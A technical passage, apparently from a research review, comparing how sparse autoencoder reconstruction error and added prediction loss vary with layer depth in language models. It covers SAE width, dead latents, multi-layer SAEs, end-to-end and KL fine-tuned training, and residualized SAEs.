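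In Qwen3-1.7B, FVU is low at layers 20 to 24, starting about three quarters of the way through the network. Specialisation might start that early in some models, or a few extreme activations could be inflating the variance in FVU's denominator and making reconstruction there look better than it is.

### Width, training tokens and dead latents

Some differences between layers could come from the SAEs instead of the activations. Researchers normally use the same width and number of training tokens at every layer. Lieberum and colleagues, for example, chose the number of training tokens based only on width.

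Width probably explains little of the rise in reconstruction error with depth in GPT-2 small. Gao and colleagues found that error on the model's activations falls with the number of latents $n$ roughly as $n^{-0.26}$, so doubling the width reduces error by about 16 percent. In Bloom's suite, the unexplained variance is about ten times as high at layer 10 as at layer 0. If the same exponent held at every layer, bringing layer 10 down to layer 0's level would take several thousand times as many latents. The exponent may vary with depth, but error would have to fall much faster with width at late layers for any practical increase in width to remove the difference.

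Autoencoders for early layers needed more tokens to converge in OpenAI's sweep, so training on the same number of tokens at every layer probably raises the error at early layers. This can't explain why those layers have the lowest error in GPT-2 small, but it could explain part of the early peak in error in Qwen3-1.7B.

SAEs may need more training tokens at early layers because activations there depend heavily on the identity of each token. An SAE has few chances to learn a latent for a rare token, even if that latent is simple. This is a guess, since Gao and colleagues don't explain the difference.

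Wider SAEs also need longer training. In GPT-2 small, the number of tokens to convergence grew roughly as $n^{0.6}$, where $n$ is the number of latents, so an SAE eight times as wide would need about 3.5 times as many tokens. For Gemma 2 9B, Lieberum and colleagues trained SAEs with eight times as many latents on only twice as many tokens. The wide SAEs may therefore have stopped further from convergence than the narrow ones, especially at early layers, unless the narrow ones were trained on more tokens than they needed.

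Dead latents reduce an SAE's usable width, and their number can vary greatly between layers. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that identical SAEs had almost no dead latents on GPT-2, but 72 percent of their latents were dead on AlphaFold3, which predicts protein structures. Within ESM3, another protein model, the rate ranged from 20 to 80 percent.

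The paper traces the problem to dimensions whose average value is large compared with their variation between tokens. These dimensions shift every activation in the same direction. Latents that point the other way do not activate at the start of training, so they receive no gradient, although some can begin to activate later as competing latents shrink.

Dead latents probably matter less for residual-stream SAEs on language models than for SAEs on ESM3. In the Llama Scope suite, Wang and colleagues found the most dead latents in SAEs on attention outputs and on the outputs of the last two MLP layers. In Bloom's suite, up to 20 percent of latents are dead in the early layers. If error scales with the number of live latents to the power of −0.26, losing 20 percent of them would raise error by only about 6 percent. Losing 80 percent, as in the worst case in ESM3, would raise it by about half.

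### One autoencoder for every layer

Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2024), in *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*, trained a single SAE on residual-stream activations taken after every block of a model. They used each activation as a separate training example, whichever layer it came from. All layers therefore shared the same latents and training run, which removes chance differences between separately trained SAEs.

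The team standardised the activations and used FVU as the training loss, so that layers with longer vectors wouldn't dominate. Each SAE had 64 times as many latents as the stream has dimensions and 32 active latents per activation. Most trained on a billion tokens. The team then spliced in the reconstructions one layer at a time and averaged the results over layers:

| Model | Average FVU | Average delta loss |
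|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.097 | 0.565 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.106 | 0.432 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.081 | 0.414 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.095 | 0.404 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.106 | 0.487 |
| GPT-2 small | 0.093 | 0.759 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.210 | 1.483 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.299 | 0.347 |

Llama 3.2 3B has the highest reconstruction error but the lowest delta loss. The autoencoders for Gemma 2 2B were trained for about 2.5 billion tokens because their results improved more slowly, and they still have by far the largest delta loss.

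Lawson and colleagues published the error and delta loss at each layer only as plots. They trained a separate SAE of the same width for each layer of the three smallest Pythia models. Each did best on its own layer, while the shared SAE performed comparably and more consistently across layers.

In Pythia-410M, one shared SAE covered 24 layers with 65,536 latents, as many as each separate SAE had for a single layer. Width per layer therefore doesn't seem to be the main limit on reconstruction in these models. But the shared SAE had more training data, because each token gave it 24 activations instead of one.

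For the separate SAEs on Pythia-410M, FVU changes sharply between layers 4 and 5. A single direction begins to dominate the variance at the same point, so some of the change probably comes from the total variance, which is the denominator of FVU.

Making the shared SAE wider generally reduced both FVU and delta loss, but at the last layer the widest SAEs had higher FVU. Lawson and colleagues attribute this to changes in the number of dead latents. The extra loss term they used to revive dead latents measured absolute error, so it depended on the norm of the activations, which is largest near the last layer. Training, as well as the activations themselves, can therefore raise the error in late layers.

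They left the last layer out of their comparison with the separate SAEs. They expected its structure to be very different because it represents only the model's next-token predictions.

When latents were shared across layers, most were active at several layers over many tokens, but on any one token a latent was usually active at only one layer. A token's reconstruction therefore changes considerably with depth, even though its activations at neighbouring layers are similar.

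Lawson and colleagues also tested a variant that first used a learned linear map to translate each layer's activations into a form closer to the final layer's. In Pythia-70M, the average fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) fell from 0.097 to 0.030 and delta loss from 0.565 to 0.274. In Pythia-410M, FVU fell slightly, from 0.081 to 0.073, but delta loss doubled to 0.827. They measured FVU on the translated activations, so some of the decrease may come from the map stretching some directions and shrinking others.

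### What the SAEs fail to capture

The remaining error is partly systematic. In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) tried to predict SAE errors in Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 8B from the original activations. They skipped the first 200 tokens of each text so that token position wouldn't affect the results.

First they fitted a matrix $B$ that predicts the error vector from the activation. This splits the error into a linear part and a remainder, which they call nonlinear error:

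$$x - \hat{x} = Bx + e_{\mathrm{nonlinear}}$$

The linear part explained between 15 and 72 percent of the variance in the error, depending on the SAE. It was smaller for wider SAEs, so it probably includes features that narrower SAEs hadn't learned.

At the middle layers of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, nonlinear error stayed roughly constant as SAE width increased at a fixed L0. It fell somewhat at layers 5 and 19 of the 2B model and layers 9 and 31 of the 9B model. Engels and colleagues are cautious about this difference because fewer SAEs exist at the layers outside the middle. If the difference is real, greater width reduces nonlinear error less in the middle of these models than at the layers on either side.

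At layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, replacing the SAE's encoder with a slower but better search for the active latents and their values reduced total FVU by only 3 to 5 percent. The SAE's directions stayed the same, and nonlinear error hardly changed. The limit on reconstruction therefore seems to come less from how the SAE selects latents than from describing the activation as a sparse sum of fixed directions.

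Gao and colleagues found a similar floor in GPT-4. Their formula for normalised MSE includes a part that remains however wide the SAE becomes:

$$\exp(-1.32 - 0.085 \log k)$$

"Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders" fits a formula for reconstruction error that includes a term that doesn't shrink as the SAE gets wider. This term is about 0.20 with 32 active latents and 0.18 with 128. The paper suggests that activations contain components with different amounts of structure, and that some may be pure noise. SAEs trained on random Gaussian data improved very slowly with width, with an exponent of 0.04, compared with 0.26 for language model activations. If some layers contain more of these noise-like components, their error would stay higher at any practical width. The formula was fitted at a single depth in GPT-4, so it can't show which layers those are.

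Engels and colleagues also tried to predict the size of the error on each token, and the accuracy of these predictions varies clearly with depth. For SAEs with an L0 of about 50, a linear function of the activation predicts the squared length of the error poorly in the first few layers. Through most of the network, it explains about 80 to 95 percent of the variation, with a slight dip in the middle-to-late layers. The share it explains then drops steeply in the last few layers.

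If an error consists of omitted features that are nearly orthogonal to one another, a linear function of the activation should predict the error's squared length well. Such predictions score high through most of the network, which is consistent with this explanation. In the first few layers of Gemma 2 9B, the token's identity predicts the error better than the activation does, so the difficulty there seems to depend mainly on the token. The scores drop at the end of the network, where errors follow a different pattern again, so a single cause is unlikely to explain the error at every depth.

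## How the training objective changes the profile

Ordinary SAE training never runs the blocks after the splice, so it penalises an error only for its size, not for its effect on the predictions. *Features that Make a Difference* (Olmo, Wilson and colleagues, 2024) found that in GPT-2, the effects of equally large changes on the loss can differ by three orders of magnitude, depending on the direction of the change.

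Other training methods take the model's output into account. Comparing them with ordinary training at several layers gives an estimate of how much of the layer profile comes from the training objective.

### End-to-end training

Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, splice the SAE into the model during training. They freeze the model's weights and train the SAE to minimise

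$$\mathrm{KL}(q, p) + \varphi\,\|f(x_l)\|_1$$

where $q$ and $p$ are the predictions of the spliced and intact models. Nothing in this loss requires the reconstruction to resemble the activation. Any vector will do if the remaining blocks turn it into the right predictions.

A second version also compares the two models' streams at later layers:

$$\mathrm{KL}(q, p) + \varphi\,\|f(x_l)\|_1 + \frac{\beta_l}{L-l}\sum_{k>l}\|\hat{x}_k - x_k\|_2^2$$

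Here $\hat{x}_k$ is the residual stream after $k$ blocks in the spliced model. The extra term discourages the SAE from reaching the right prediction through later activations that differ from the original model's. The objective still doesn't directly penalize reconstruction error at the splice.

The group trained both versions and ordinary L1 SAEs on GPT-2 small, each with 46,080 latents and about 410 million tokens. Their layer numbers match Bloom's, so layer 6 comes after six blocks. The table gives delta loss, with L0 in brackets:

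| Layer | Ordinary SAE | End-to-end SAE | End-to-end SAE that also matches later layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.101 (18.4), 0.016 (73.5) | 0.043 (18.6), 0.020 (33.4) | 0.039 (17.9), 0.015 (36.2) |
| 6 | 0.228 (42.8), 0.144 (69.4) | 0.099 (39.7), 0.145 (27.5) | 0.124 (36.8) |
| 10 | 0.202 (74.9), 0.122 (162.7) | 0.131 (62.3) | 0.144 (70.2) |

End-to-end training lowers the loss at all three layers, but the L0 values differ too much to read a profile straight from the table. Fitting a straight line on logarithmic axes through each pair of points gives estimates at an L0 of 62:

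| Layer | Ordinary SAE | End-to-end SAE | Difference | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.020 | 0.009 | 0.011 | 56% |
| 6 | 0.160 | 0.062 | 0.098 | 61% |
| 10 | 0.228 | 0.131 | 0.097 | 42% |

The end-to-end estimates for layers 2 and 6 are rough because they extrapolate from sparser SAEs. But the layer 6 estimate agrees with the group's own comparison, in which end-to-end SAEs had less than 45 percent of the ordinary SAEs' delta loss at L0 values from 50 to 300.

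Delta loss rises with depth under either objective, so ordinary training doesn't create the rise, but it does enlarge it between layers 2 and 6. There, delta loss increases by 0.14 for ordinary SAEs and 0.05 for end-to-end ones. Between layers 6 and 10, it increases by 0.07 for both. Perhaps activations near the output consist mostly of information used for the prediction, so an SAE would have less it could safely discard.

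Layer 10 has the smallest percentage reduction at a fixed L0, but it ranks above layer 2 when the comparison fixes the loss instead. To match the end-to-end SAEs' loss, ordinary SAEs need about 1.9 times as many active latents at layer 2, 2.5 times as many at layer 6 and 2.3 times as many at layer 10. Extra latents reduce the loss more slowly at layer 10, so matching even a modest reduction there takes many of them. These results therefore don't establish which layer benefits most.

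Extra computation probably doesn't explain the gain. End-to-end training took 3.3 times as long as ordinary training at layer 2 and 1.9 times as long at layer 10, where fewer blocks remain to run. But when Braun and colleagues trained ordinary SAEs at layer 6 on twice as much data or with two thirds more latents, the trade-off between L0 and loss hardly improved.

### Lower loss without a faithful copy

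The main objection to training an SAE on the model's output is that it may preserve the predictions without describing the layer's activations. The reconstructions in ScopeSAE, by Zeng and colleagues, already give reason for concern because they lower the loss while changing the model's predictions more than an ordinary SAE does.

The lengths of the reconstructions in GPT-2 small give the objection a lot of support. The table shows their average length as a share of the original activation's, leaving out the first token:

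| Layer | Ordinary SAE | End-to-end SAE | End-to-end SAE that also matches later layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.98 | 0.67 | 0.74 |
| 6 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.56 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.15 | 0.32 |

The L1 penalty pushes the SAE towards reconstructions that are too short. These do limited damage because each block normalises its input, but they still change the computation. With the SAE at layer 10, the outputs of later blocks have nearly seven times as much weight relative to the reconstruction as they should.

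Rescaling the activations before comparing them greatly improved the variance explained by the end-to-end SAEs, but ordinary SAEs still explained more, so length isn't the only difference. End-to-end SAEs trained from different random seeds also learned quite different latents, whereas ordinary SAEs learned similar ones. Many sets of directions apparently lead to the same predictions, so a low delta loss doesn't show that an SAE has found the set the model uses.

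*Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* compares three types of SAE at layer 6 and finds that moving an activation along a latent changes the model's predictions least when the latent comes from the purely end-to-end SAE. If end-to-end latents were the directions that matter most to the model, they should have had more effect than ordinary latents. This SAE's errors were also unusual in that KL divergence stayed low as the experimenters extended them to a length of about 50, then rose sharply. Two real activations at this layer are about 82 apart on average, so the SAE can move an activation a long way before the predictions change much. The paper's tentative explanation is that end-to-end latents spread too evenly over the stream's dimensions, including those that real activations rarely use.

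Much of the objection does not apply to the version that also matches later layers. Its latents are stable across seeds and closer to those of ordinary SAEs. Its errors in later layers are nearly the same as an ordinary SAE's, even though it uses about half as many active latents for a similar loss. Its latents were also at least as interpretable as ordinary ones under automated scoring, in which one language model describes a latent and another uses the description to predict when it activates.

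This version is therefore a safer guide to how much loss the ordinary objective causes. At equal L0, again estimated by interpolation, it reduces delta loss by about 63 percent at layer 2, 53 percent at layer 6 and 32 percent at layer 10. The decline with depth is partly uncertain because the group set $\beta_l$ to 2.5 at layers 2 and 6 but 0.05 at layer 10, so the three SAEs didn't have quite the same objective.

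### Cheaper corrections

Most of the gain doesn't require end-to-end training from the start. Karvonen (2025), in *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, trains an SAE in the ordinary way and changes the objective only for the last 25 million tokens:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(q, p)\right)$$

He resets $\alpha$ on every batch so that the two terms have equal weight. This matters for comparisons between layers, because the ratio of squared error to KL divergence ranged from 50 to 1,000 depending on the model, the layer and whether he normalised the activations. With a fixed $\alpha$, SAEs at different layers would in effect have different objectives.

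The short fine-tune reduced delta loss by 20 to 50 percent in Gemma 2 2B and Pythia-160M. At most sparsity levels in Gemma, it matched or outperformed full end-to-end training. With only 20 active latents, it did worse and had not finished converging. Dropping the reconstruction term barely changed the prediction loss but made the reconstructions much worse, so keeping the term adds little prediction loss here.

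Fine-tuning may also degrade the latents less than full end-to-end training does. In Karvonen's tests, SAEs with full end-to-end training did notably worse on several SAEBench measures, including how cleanly they separate related facts about the same subject, despite a similar prediction loss. The fine-tuned SAEs did better on some measures and worse on others.

Another method from 2025 leaves the SAE alone and adapts the language model to it. It adds a small correction to the model's weight matrices:

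$$W' = W + BA$$

The matrices $B$ and $A$ are narrow, so their product has low rank and few weights need training. Training them reduced delta loss on Gemma Scope SAEs by 30 to 55 percent in tests that varied the layer, SAE width, sparsity and model size. Reductions in that range can't reshape a steep profile. Even if delta loss fell by 30 percent at one layer and 55 percent at another, the ratio between the two would change by a factor of only about 1.6, whereas the delta losses of ordinary SAEs at layers 2 and 10 of GPT-2 small differ about elevenfold.

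Adapting the model also changes what the test measures, because the adapted blocks can learn to compensate for information that the SAE dropped. A lower loss then no longer means that the SAE kept what the original blocks need. Fine-tuning the SAE is better for a layer profile because it leaves those blocks unchanged. In Karvonen's comparison on Gemma 2 2B, it also worked slightly better than adapting the model and much better than adapting only the blocks after the SAE.

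He ran these comparisons only at layer 12, so his range of 20 to 50 percent can't be used to correct a profile layer by layer.

Olmo and colleagues change how the SAE picks its latents rather than the objective it minimises. Their version of TopK favours latents whose directions line up with the gradient of the prediction loss. At layer 7 of GPT-2 small, where they compared prediction losses, it added slightly less loss than ordinary TopK at the same L0. But the gradient depends on the token that actually comes next, so the choice of latents could leak some information about that token, which is a serious concern when the gain is so small.

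In their measurements, the gradient predicted the effect of a small change best in later layers. The percentage reduction in the end-to-end results was smaller at layer 10, even though the gradient measurements might suggest that output-aware training should help most in later layers.

### Residualized autoencoders

Poduval, Yeung and colleagues (2026), in *ReSAE*, change the target of training without using the model's output. Much of a layer's activation is information carried forward from earlier layers, which ordinary SAEs learn again at every layer. A residualized SAE leaves that part to a linear prediction. The method works as follows:

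1. Choose a few layers of the model.
2. Fit a matrix $A$ and a vector $c$ that predict the activation at each chosen layer from the one before.
3. Train an SAE on the remainder, $r = x_{\mathrm{later}} - (A\,x_{\mathrm{earlier}} + c)$.
4. Add the prediction back to the SAE's output to rebuild the full activation:

$$\hat{x}_{\mathrm{later}} = A\,\hat{x}_{\mathrm{earlier}} + c + \hat{r}$$

The group tested layers 0, 6, 12 and 18 of Pythia-1.4B and three sets of layers from 2 to 26 in Gemma 2 9B. In Pythia, the residualized SAEs explained less variance than ordinary ones (78 to 86 percent, compared with 82 to 90 percent, depending on $k$), but they added less loss when every SAE received the original model's activations. With $k = 320$, the loss rose from 2.260 to 2.398, an increase of 0.138. In Gemma, with $k = 160$, the increase was between 0.026 and 0.058.

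The experiment splices in SAEs at all the chosen layers, but the last splice overwrites the whole residual stream and, in this test, doesn't depend on what the earlier splices did to the model. These figures are therefore effectively delta losses for the last layer spliced (layer 18 in Pythia and layer 26 in Gemma), not a profile across layers.

They also don't compare the two kinds of SAE at equal L0. The reconstruction at Pythia's layer 18 includes latents from all four SAEs, because the linear predictions carry the earlier ones forward. With $k = 320$, up to 1,280 latents are active in a stream of 2,048 dimensions, compared with 320 for an ordinary SAE. This difference alone could lower the loss. If the test predicts from the original earlier activations instead of their reconstructions, part of the stream also bypasses the latents.

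The method has a clearer advantage when each SAE receives activations that earlier splices have already altered. In Gemma, the residualized SAEs then added 0.74 to 1.09 nats of loss, compared with 1.59 to 2.37 for the ordinary ones. In Pythia, the residualized SAEs did better only with 160 or more active latents per SAE.

### Where the ordinary objective spends its latents

A large gain from output-aware training at a layer suggests that the ordinary objective was using latents there for directions that matter little for prediction. Braun and colleagues found a clear case at layer 10 of GPT-2 small, where the direction with the most variance is almost exactly the direction of the very long first-token vectors. At later positions, replacing an activation's component along this direction with one from another text changed the predictions by a KL divergence of only 0.01, the smallest change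 among the top 30 directions.

The ordinary SAE still reproduces that component accurately, because the component contributes so much to squared error. It has a cluster of 593 latents that point away from the direction, while the end-to-end SAE that matches later layers has only two latents in that region. That end-to-end SAE reproduces the component well on first tokens but poorly elsewhere. The cluster is less than 2 percent of the ordinary SAE's live latents, so it probably explains only part of the gain at layer 10.

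At layer 6, ordinary SAEs also appear to make finer distinctions than the model's predictions require. They have separate latents for "by" in phrases such as "led by", "killed by" and "stop by", while the same kind of end-to-end SAE has latents that respond to "by" in a wide range of contexts.

Wasted latents can't be the whole explanation. Karvonen found that a rank-2 correction to the SAE's own weights captured more than half of the benefit of fine-tuning. Such a correction to the decoder can change the reconstruction along only two directions, which is far too little to give thousands of latents new meanings. A rank-2 correction to the encoder could alter which latents activate, but it is just as restricted. Adding a small trained layer after an SAE achieved about 60 percent of the benefit of fine-tuning, but it added almost nothing to an SAE that had already been fine-tuned, so the gains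 from the two methods overlap. At layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, much of the avoidable loss seems to come from a simple error shared by otherwise useful latents. A large gain from fine-tuning at another layer could have the same cause, unless a low-rank correction there recovers much less of the gain.
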